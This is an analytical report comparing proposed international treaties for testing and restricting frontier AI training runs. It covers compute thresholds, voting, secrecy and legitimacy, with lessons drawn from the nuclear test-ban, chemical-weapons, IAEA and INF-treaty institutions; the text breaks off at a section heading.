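*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The treaty would ban anyone from building such an AI and would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce the ban. The drafters call their numbers guesses and note that they aren't policymakers.

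Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. States must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the agency before they start. Smaller runs, which take up to about a week on 16 H100 chips, need no report. The drafters estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so training today's leading models would almost certainly be illegal.

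A state's report must include the training code and an estimate of the computation. The state must also give the agency's staff supervised access to the training data. The agency can refuse a training run if it doesn't get enough access. It can also request copies of the model during training and at the end.

Under Article XIII, the agency's own officials test these models, either at its facilities or in data centres that it monitors. Other states may learn which tests the officials ran and see a summary of the results, but they get no access to a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees. The agency's Director-General can release more information, even to the public, if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of extinction.

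The tests are mainly meant to show whether the thresholds need to change. The drafters would have preferred to limit training by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a test can reveal a dangerous model only after someone has built it. A later version of the design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adds that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training. That would require more invasive monitoring.

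Tests of smaller models would still give the agency useful warnings. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If so, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^23 next year and 1.1 × 10^23 the year after. The agency could detect this trend by testing the models that states may still train, and could then lower the limit.

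The agency can also order a pause on an individual model if its monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours. The draft doesn't set a test score that would trigger a pause. This would let the agency respond to dangers nobody had anticipated, but a developer couldn't tell beforehand what would stop its model, and a state that suspected bias would have no standard to cite.

### Who appoints, votes and pays

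Every member state has one vote in the ISIA's Conference of the Parties, which adopts the budget. The Conference also elects ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) hold the other seats. The Council appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds majority for a four-year term, renewable once. Member states fund the agency on a scale based on the UN's, with a minimum and maximum that the Council sets.

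Unlike in the Security Council, the permanent members have no veto. If all fifteen members vote, eight votes decide most questions, so the elected members can outvote the permanent ones. But appointing a Director-General or exempting a class of training runs takes ten votes, so the five permanent members and one ally could block either.

The Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Only ten Council members have to attend, so six votes could be enough to keep a new threshold in force for the whole world.

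Scher and colleagues replace this Council with one whose only initial members are the United States and China. They argue that these states' participation matters most and that a small group can change the rules faster. But if both members must agree, either can block a change.

### A pause called by national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the treaty is conditional in that AI development would pause when AI safety institutes determine that its risks, including loss of human control, have become unacceptable. The treaty creates no central testing agency.

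The institutes would set the computation threshold, choose how to count the operations and revise both over time. They could add other measures to the threshold, so test scores might eventually help decide which models the treaty covers. The institutes or other public bodies would repeatedly test each model above the threshold during development, with some access to its inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

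Tests have a larger role here than in the ISIA draft because they are part of the case for or against each model. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations can't give total confidence in a model's safety. Their treaty therefore requires developers to convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, so weak evidence counts against the developer.

The proposal doesn't specify how many institutes have to agree before a pause. If one is enough, a rival state's institute could halt any foreign model. If all of them must agree, the home state's institute could protect its own developers.

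In practice, the home state's institute might decide alone. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdictions and would then have to recognise each other's results. The home state is also responsible for making its developer pause. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but these inspections would mainly cover chips and data centres.

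### Certifying states instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states. To earn a certificate, a state would have to put agreed minimum standards into law and show that its regulator can enforce them. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States can keep out airlines from a country whose oversight falls short.

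Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states and stop selling AI chips to those states. The IAIO could make these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments usually need political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, but this rule would make punishment automatic, so they would need political will to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a large market left, others might follow and the stronger version of the scheme could collapse.

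In one version, states would license companies, large data centres and any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer would send its plans to the national regulator before training, and the developer or a third party would test the model. The IAIO wouldn't need access to the model, but it could monitor companies for a state that asked it to. This would help the roughly 150 states without an institute able to check a disputed score.

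The best evidence for this approach comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they acknowledge that it is hard to know how much money laundering the task force prevents. A certified AI regulator could likewise follow every procedure and still underestimate a model. If two institutes scored a model at 44 and 57, the IAIO could check whether each had followed the rules, but if both had, the check would not show which score was more accurate.

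The proposal also excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, while the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would ideally cover such AI. A government could therefore avoid the IAIO's standards by taking over a civilian project. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and think a civilian system could help states prepare for them.

### Who would hold the five powers

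| Power | ISIA draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Jurisdictional certification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the tests | The agency | National institutes | The IAIO sets minimum standards; national regulators fill in the details |
| Running them | The agency's officials | National institutes or other public bodies | Developers or third parties |
| Deciding coverage | The agency, using the treaty's FLOP limits | National institutes, using a FLOP threshold they set | National regulators, under the IAIO's standards |
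| Reviewing the decision | Executive Council | Not specified | National procedures; the IAIO reviews only the state's system |
| Acting on it | The agency can order a pause; states enforce it | States | The home state; other certified states can restrict trade |

Only the ISIA draft gives most of these powers to an international body. This makes it clear who is responsible, but the officials who run the tests work for the agency that decides how to respond to the results. The agency's Executive Council could correct a mistake, although its members are governments and may lack the expertise to recognise one.

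### One training run under each design

Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100 chips, which would take about 23 days at 40% of the chips' peak speed. The run would have to be reported to the ISIA. It is slightly too small to need the licence that Trager and colleagues suggest, so suppose that the other two designs use a lower threshold.

Under the ISIA draft, the developer tells its home state about a training run, and the state reports it to the agency on 1 March. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, so training can begin on 31 March and end around 23 April, which makes the wait longer than the training. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, though the home state can appeal against excessive delay. When training ends, the agency's officials test the finished model, with no deadline.

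The agency keeps reported runs confidential unless it finds a violation, so a challenging state might not know that the model exists until the developer releases it or the agency shares a summary of the tests. If the agency orders a pause, the home state can complain to the Executive Council, but the draft doesn't specify whether the pause continues in the meantime.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the home state's institute would probably be the first to learn of the training run, either from the developer or from a cloud company that has to report how much computation its customers use. The institute could test the model once a week and finish three rounds before training ended, though such short rounds might be little more than quick checks. If the institute found an unacceptable risk, the home state could still refuse to enforce a pause.

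Under jurisdictional certification, the national regulator receives the plans before training, the developer or a third party tests the model, and the regulator decides whether to allow its release. The IAIO might never hear of the model. If the regulator wrongly approved a dangerous model, the IAIO could withdraw the state's certificate following an audit, probably long after the release. Withdrawal would penalise the state's whole AI industry for one model, so the IAIO's board might hesitate.

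### Can an international body keep up?

AI develops faster than most international decisions are made, as Moonshot's jump from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro showed. To keep up, the ISIA proposal gives the Director-General emergency powers and sets dispute deadlines in hours and days. Trager and colleagues want to keep enforcement with national regulators because regulators can react faster than an agency that has to refer violations to the UN Security Council.

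The emergency powers allow quick changes to a FLOP limit but don't speed up a test. They would also be little help if training computation stopped being a good guide to danger. Replacing the FLOP limits with a capability threshold would probably require an amendment to the treaty, which any member state can block. The treaty makes amendments difficult so that governments can't weaken it under short-term pressure, but this also makes it harder to fix.

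National regulators are faster than an international agency only if they want to act. The US government restricted Fable and Mythos three days after their release, but a home state that benefits from a model may take much longer. An international agency could press that state to act if the agency knows about the model.

### Control by powerful members

The ISIA proposal acknowledges that states might not trust the agency to be independent of its most powerful members. It still gives the permanent members of the Security Council guaranteed seats, arguing that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed without those countries. As an alternative, it suggests centralising only the functions that need a single authority, such as setting the limits, and letting states make their own arrangements for checking each other.

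Trager and colleagues also accept that powerful states may not join without extra influence. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. The seats would change hands as countries caught up or fell behind. The proposal would balance these states with less advanced ones, technical experts and civil society groups.

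The two-member Council would go much further, because a joint decision by the United States and China could bind every other member, including states that a dangerous model might harm. Scher and colleagues propose adding members over time and offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions if these incentives fail. A state that complied under such pressure might not accept the decisions as legitimate, and it might stop complying if the pressure eased.

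Powerful states could also control an agency through its staff, without dominating its votes. Most people who know how to test advanced models work in a few countries, so an agency that hired only the most experienced applicants could end up with mainly American, British and Chinese testers. Trager and colleagues propose electing the IAIO's staff for limited terms with regional quotas. This would spread the jobs more fairly, but the agency might lose skilled testers just as they became familiar with the work.

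### Many models in one place

The ISIA could hold training code and copies of models from every member state, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The draft calls for strong security and requires access logs and protection against copying when ISIA staff examine training data. The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would also limit what spies could steal, because new models would be much smaller than today's leading ones. An agency that tested leading models without banning them would be a far more valuable target.

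Trager and colleagues think secrets would probably leak if an international body examined the most advanced companies. Their design keeps these secrets with national regulators, which don't pass them on to the IAIO. But the standards can also reveal secrets. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. The IAIO would need to lower its threshold, but explaining why could help rivals make the same discovery.

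Trager and colleagues suggest letting a state recommend a standard without giving its reason, or give the reason to only a few staff, as the IAEA does when it handles intelligence from its members. They expect these measures to help but not to fully solve the problem. States asked to accept an unexplained threshold may suspect that it serves the country that proposed it.

Keeping other states away from a model also makes it harder to catch testing mistakes. If the ISIA alone tested a model, nobody would notice a gap like the one between Singapore's and South Korea's agent scores. The agency could reduce this risk by having a second team repeat each test independently.

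### Is a new body necessary?

A dedicated body could spread the cost of skilled testers and secure facilities across many states and apply the same methods everywhere. Its results might also be more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to an elevator company's, since a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator would be less credible. Trager and colleagues quote him in support of international monitoring of companies.

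Maas and Villalobos think new institutions might deal better with the novelty and high stakes of advanced AI. But they warn that states increasingly prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. States could instead strengthen a network like NAAIMES, which already has staff and some experience of joint testing. But NAAIMES doesn't include China, and its members have no shared power to examine a model that a developer wants to keep private.

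Trager and colleagues also consider a club of friendly states. Such a club could start sooner and share secrets more easily, but states outside it would have less reason to accept its decisions. A club could also apply strict standards among its members while a wider agreement set a minimum for everyone. A new body would be most useful where rivals need a tester that neither controls, but an existing institute could run routine tests of an ally's models more cheaply.

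### If the leading states refuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, they wrote that the political will was still missing. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

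By the ISIA draft's own estimates, a treaty would achieve little unless both the United States and China joined. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both paused but the pause wasn't enforced elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The draft allows sanctions and cyberattacks against states that refuse to cooperate and, as a last resort, military strikes on their AI facilities. Threatening the United States or China with such strikes would be extremely dangerous, so the draft depends on persuading them to join.

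Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only after a crisis. Scholefield and colleagues have a similar concern and want companies to report incidents so that evidence of harm reaches the public sooner. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, US-Chinese talks produced a proposal for an alert system, not a testing body. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, but warned that it needed the United States and China on board.

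Jurisdictional certification could start without them, but the trade bans would work poorly. A small country that lost access to most of the world's AI chips would have a strong reason to change its laws. But if the United States remained uncertified, other countries would have to give up products made with American AI, and Washington could retaliate by restricting chips and models. The certified states would probably suffer more than the country they were trying to influence.

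## What existing treaty agencies may decide, and why states accept it

States gave the agencies that monitor nuclear explosions and chemical weapons less power to decide than the ISIA draft would give its agency. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) gathers measurements and leaves the conclusions to its members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) started by inspecting what states declared, but its members later voted to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

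### The CTBTO measures and states judge

The 1996 test ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO oversees a network to detect them, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. The network records seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and checks the air for radioactive material.

The protocol in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), an edition of the treaty text, has the organisation's data centre test events and filter out those that look natural. But it leaves each member state to make its own final judgement on what an event was.

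Every member can get all the data, raw or processed. It can ask the data centre to apply the member's own screening rules, install its own software there, or have the centre's experts help it find the cause of an event, so even a state with no seismologists can examine an accusation.

A state that suspects a secret test can request an on-site inspection, using data from the network or from its own satellites and sensors. The Executive Council of 51 member states has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote in favour. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining or voting against it.

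If the Council approves, up to 40 inspectors can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, or 130 with an extension. No inspector may be a national of the accusing or the accused state. The accused state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report, and inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty, so governments still make that judgment after an inspection.

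These inspection rules don't apply yet because the treaty enters into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. Meanwhile, the network operates provisionally, and the CTBTO practises inspections it can't yet carry out. Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) reports that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November.

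### A suspected Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 a senior US State Department official accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it through decoupling. Decoupling means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic waves. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, decoupling in hard rock might reduce a test's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so an explosion equal to 300 tons of TNT would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The CTBTO's network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more.

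In the first of two statements, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said the network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The statement is quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), China's ambassador cites Floyd's statement as full proof that the accusation is groundless.

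The second statement, from the CTBTO (2026) on 17 February, was more cautious. The network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far too weak for anyone to determine their cause from these data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal and could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

The two statements are consistent, but the first is easily misread as clearing China. Low scores from an AI testing body would be easy to misread in the same way, so the body should publish the limits of its tests with every result.

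An inspection soon after the event might have found radioactive traces or a cavity. But the accuser and the accused are both among the nine states keeping the treaty from entering into force. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, adds that the time since the alleged test makes it even harder to investigate.

### An inspection that no one has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies mainly on declarations. States list their chemical weapons and relevant factories, and OPCW inspectors check the lists. A state that suspects another of leaving something out can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory.

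The OPCW's voting rule is the reverse of the CTBTO's. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accusing and accused states can't take part in the vote.

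| | Test ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council members | 51 | 41 |
| Votes needed | 30 to start an inspection | 31 to stop one |
| Time to decide | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| If the council is evenly split | No inspection | The inspection goes ahead |
| Who reviews the inspectors' report | The council | The council |
| Use so far | None, because the treaty isn't in force | None, because no state has asked |

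OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. Members preferred to request missions arranged case by case, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The OPCW attributes this to the nature of today's chemical threats, and notes that the drafters designed challenge inspections for a different political environment. Accusing states may also worry that finding nothing will clear the suspect, or that the request will reveal their intelligence sources.

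The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well an inspection would work. By May 2025, 51 member states hadn't told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. Inspectors can normally work for the OPCW for at most seven years, and it reports that this limit makes it harder to keep the necessary skills. In 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors. The limited terms that Trager and colleagues propose for the IAIO's staff would probably cause the same problem.

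### From measuring to blaming in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observers thought Syria had eliminated the programme under OPCW verification by 2016. But reports of attacks continued. An OPCW fact-finding mission investigated whether the attacks involved chemical weapons, and a joint investigation with the UN identified who was responsible. The joint investigation blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, did not renew the joint investigation's mandate.

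Britain and 11 other countries then asked for a special session of all OPCW members (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, 2018). In June 2018 the session adopted *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), which instructed the agency's own staff to identify who carried out attacks in Syria. SIPRI gives the vote as 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. The 82 votes in favor were 77% of those cast for or against, but came from only 42% of the OPCW's 193 members, because many states abstained or didn't vote.

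*Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018) declared Russia's "categorical disagreement" and objected to politicising the agency. A statement published by the Russian Embassy in Sri Lanka called the decision illegitimate, argued that the members had exceeded their mandate, and added that Russia had joined "a completely different organisation". *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (2018) argued for Syria that the convention provided no legal basis for the decision. The decision's supporters relied on the members' general power to review compliance and take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope. That power is broad but doesn't explicitly include naming perpetrators, so both sides had an argument.

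The dispute spread to the OPCW's budget, which members normally approved by consensus. In November 2018 Russia and Iran insisted on a budget vote, the first in the agency's history. Gulf Times reports that the budget passed by 99 to 27. The Moscow Times reports that a Chinese-Russian attempt to undercut the new powers failed by 82 to 30.

The OPCW used those powers in April 2020, when it published a report blaming President Bashar al-Assad's government for two sarin attacks in 2017 on Ltamenah, in northern Syria (al-bab, *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, 2021). By the time of the attacks, Syria was supposed to have no sarin, so it had either hidden some or made more. In 2021 OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported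 Syria.

Inspectors got much better access after Assad fell in December 2024. In March 2026, a UN official told the Security Council that there were more than a hundred additional suspected sites (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). The OPCW (2026) then described a visit to a site with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. It had learned of the site from chemical weapons experts who had worked for Assad. In May, SpaceWar reported that the OPCW was still analysing chemicals and equipment found in Syria. These finds support the suspicion that Syria's original declaration was incomplete, but they don't show who carried out each attack.

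The 2018 vote brought an existing split over Syria into the OPCW, which had usually worked by consensus. The agency kept its budget and the support of most voting members. It lost Russia's cooperation on this issue, and it had never had much cooperation from Assad's government.

An AI testing body could go through similar stages, first measuring a model, then ruling on whether the treaty covers it, and then accusing the home state of hiding it. Drafters who want the body to make such accusations should include that power before states join. If members add it later by majority vote, the outvoted states can dispute the procedure as well as the finding.

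### What inspectors know after losing access

The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Wasil explains that the agency can't punish violations itself but can report them to the UN Security Council. Its inspections of Iran's secret nuclear work in the 2000s led to sanctions and eventually to a deal that gave inspectors more access. The deal weakened after the United States left it in 2018.

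Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Just before the attacks, the agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Without access, inspectors could look for activity in satellite images, but they couldn't confirm where the uranium was.

An AI testing body that lost access would have even less to rely on. Its last test score would soon be out of date, because a developer can improve a model with the same chips it uses for ordinary work, whereas enriching uranium further takes centrifuges. Satellite images of a data centre wouldn't show which model was running inside.

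### Five sources of legitimacy

Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the test ban treaty has near-universal support and 188 signatures. But the CTBTO has never had to rule against a member, and China welcomed the agency's first statement on the alleged test because it helped China. The OPCW is a harder case for state acceptance because its findings harmed a government with a powerful ally. The rules and disputes of these agencies suggest five things that can make a state more willing to accept a ruling it dislikes.

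*Consent* means that the state agreed in advance to the body's powers and procedures. Russia had a vote in 2018 but rejected the outcome, partly because, in its view, it had never agreed to let members decide such a question. Consent is hard to maintain for AI because the tests have to change so often. The test ban treaty has a simplified procedure for technical changes. The Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, members have another 90 to object, and the change normally takes effect 180 days after its approval. The process can take about a year even if nobody objects, more than three times as long as Moonshot took to replace Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro. An AI treaty would need a faster procedure, and states would have to agree to it without knowing what tests it would produce.

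*Equal access to data* means that every member can see the evidence behind a claim. This is easier for the CTBTO because seismic records reveal few secrets, whereas the full logs of an AI test could reveal both the tasks and the model. One possible compromise, based on the treaty's rule on installing members' software at the data centre, is to let a state send its own grading program to run on the logs and receive only the grades. The testing body would first have to check that the program's output wouldn't reveal the tasks.

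*A share in votes and staff* gives states some influence over an agency and places people who understand their concerns inside it. The test ban treaty requires the CTBTO to hire mainly for competence while recruiting from as many regions as possible, and it forbids staff to take instructions from governments. A state can reject individual inspectors in advance without giving a reason, but not after it has received notice of an inspection. The same rule would suit AI testing, because a state could exclude people it suspected of spying but couldn't delay a test by objecting at the last minute.

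*A visible method* is one that outsiders can follow and check. NORSAR examined the suspected Chinese test with its own instruments and reached much the same conclusion as the CTBTO. Outsiders could not test a closed AI model this way, but a testing body could still publish its procedures, and release old tasks once it had replaced them, so that others could try them on open models.

*A good record* gives states a reason to trust results they can't check. The CTBTO's network gets constant practice from earthquakes, and the Arms Control Association considers the network more effective than the treaty's negotiators expected. The OPCW's record in Syria is mixed. It oversaw the destruction of the declared weapons but, if later findings are right, initially missed others. A new AI body could build a record by testing open models and letting other institutes repeat its work. That would show that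 it is skilled at testing, but not that it could detect a developer submitting the wrong version of a closed model.

### A voice for states without frontier models

If only the United States and China voted on the rules, as in the two-member Council described earlier, other states might not accept the rulings as legitimate. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

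The test ban treaty dealt with a similar imbalance, since few countries have nuclear weapons. It divides the 51 Council seats among six regions:

| Region | Seats | Minimum for states with relevant capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 10 | 4 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 3 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 3 |
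| Eastern Europe | 7 | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 3 |

At least a third of each region's seats, rounded up, go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities, monitoring stations, expertise or contributions to the budget, which makes a minimum of 20 seats. One seat per region rotates in alphabetical order, and rotation or elections fill the rest. No two regions together have the 30 votes needed for an inspection, so a state making an accusation has to persuade countries outside its own bloc.

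An AI treaty could count testing institutes, data centres and chip factories as relevant capabilities, along with leading models. Kenya, for example, might then qualify for one of Africa's seats because of its institute. But the United States and China may refuse to join a council unless they have guaranteed seats, as they do in the ISIA draft.

One possible compromise is to divide the powers among different groups. Every state has a legitimate interest in how much danger a treaty should tolerate, so all members could vote on the threshold. Whether a tester cheated or used a broken task is a technical question, and involving more governments wouldn't make the answer more accurate.

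Votes are also less useful to states that can't assess the evidence, and roughly 150 countries can't because they lack a capable institute. The test ban treaty gives such states free expert analysis on request and makes the output available to all members. An AI body could do the same, but its analysts would then be helping states judge the body's own work. States that wanted a second opinion would still need access to another institute.

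### The UN panel and China's new organisation

Neither of the newest international AI bodies appears to have a mandate to test models. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. It is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the verification brief discussed earlier. The panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report that doesn't prescribe policy. It can't demand access to a model or decide whether a treaty covers one, but its reports could help states agree on which dangers to test for.

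Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

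The ministry describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and governance so that AI develops beneficially, safely and fairly. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Neither description includes testing models or ruling on their status.

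WAICO's work on standards could still give it influence over the choice of tests. If its standards differed from those of NAAIMES, to which China doesn't belong, the same model could exceed the threshold under one set of standards but not the other. Each side in a dispute could then cite an international body that supported its position.

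## A dispute no one could settle: the 9M729 missile

From 2013 to 2019 the United States and Russia argued over whether a treaty between them banned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In 1988 the two rivals had found a method both could accept for measuring explosions. They never found such a method for this missile, and the treaty ended with the dispute unresolved.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, but allowed missiles with the same ranges on ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

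### How the treaty defined range

The treaty listed the existing missiles it banned, so nobody had to measure their ranges. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* notes that the list included a Soviet missile, the SS-23, whose operational range was below 500 km. Some in the Russian military still resented its inclusion decades later, but the missile's status was never in doubt.

The rule for measuring a new missile's range depended on the missile's type. A ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test. This rule was easy to apply but also easy to exploit. In 2012 Russia flew a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 km, which put it above the treaty's upper limit and so outside the ban. In its next two tests, it flew only 2,050 km. Some analysts called this a violation, but the US government never did.

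The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, so a state couldn't exempt a missile by flying it a short way. But outsiders couldn't work out the range from one flight, because a cruise missile can change direction or land with fuel left. They also needed to estimate the missile's weight and how much fuel it could hold.

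A further complication was that the treaty allowed a state to test a ship- or air-launched missile from land, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher kept only for tests.

### The American accusation

Russia began testing the missile in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, later explained that the government didn't know at first whether the missile was meant for ground launchers or for ships and aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested other reasons for the delay, such as disagreement among intelligence agencies about the missile's range, or early flights that stayed below 500 km.

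The fullest public account is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018. Coats said Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. The long flights alone could be legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and the short ones alone if its range was under 500 km. But if both launchers had fired the same missile, Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

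The American case therefore depended on showing that it was the same missile, and the United States didn't publish its evidence for this.

### Russia's answer

For years Russia refused to acknowledge the missile. The United States says it had privately given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian name for the launcher's chassis. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that a White House official, Christopher Ford, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 on 29 November 2017. Russia then confirmed that the missile existed but denied that it could fly as far as 500 km.

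A year later Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov described the 9M729 as an upgrade of a missile from the Iskander-M system. He said Russia had tested it at its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 km. That is just below the limit, as one would expect whether engineers had designed the missile to comply or officials had made up the figure. The flight couldn't settle the dispute because outsiders didn't know how much fuel was left.

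TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018) gives Ryabkov's three conditions for a proper investigation. The United States had to name the missile, identify the tests and provide objective data showing that the missile had flown too far. The United States said it had done the first two, so the argument was mainly about the third. Coats believed Russia wanted more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. That may be true, but Ryabkov's request was also reasonable, since an accused state can't answer evidence it hasn't seen.

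Russia made three accusations of its own, all of which the United States rejected:

| Russian accusation | American reply |
| --- | --- |
| Target missiles for missile-defence tests fly banned distances | They have never carried warheads, and the treaty allows old rocket stages in research |
| Armed drones fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile | Drones come back and land, so they aren't missiles |
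| Mk-41 launchers at missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland could fire cruise missiles | The land version lacks the necessary software and equipment |

The accusation about the launchers was the hardest to dismiss. American ships use Mk-41 launchers to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the land version shares some of their structure. The treaty didn't require the two versions to look different, so Russia had no easy way to check what the land version could do. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the land launchers didn't meet the treaty's definition, which it calls somewhat circular. But it suggests that the United States might still have found it useful to reassure Russia.

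### The commission and the display

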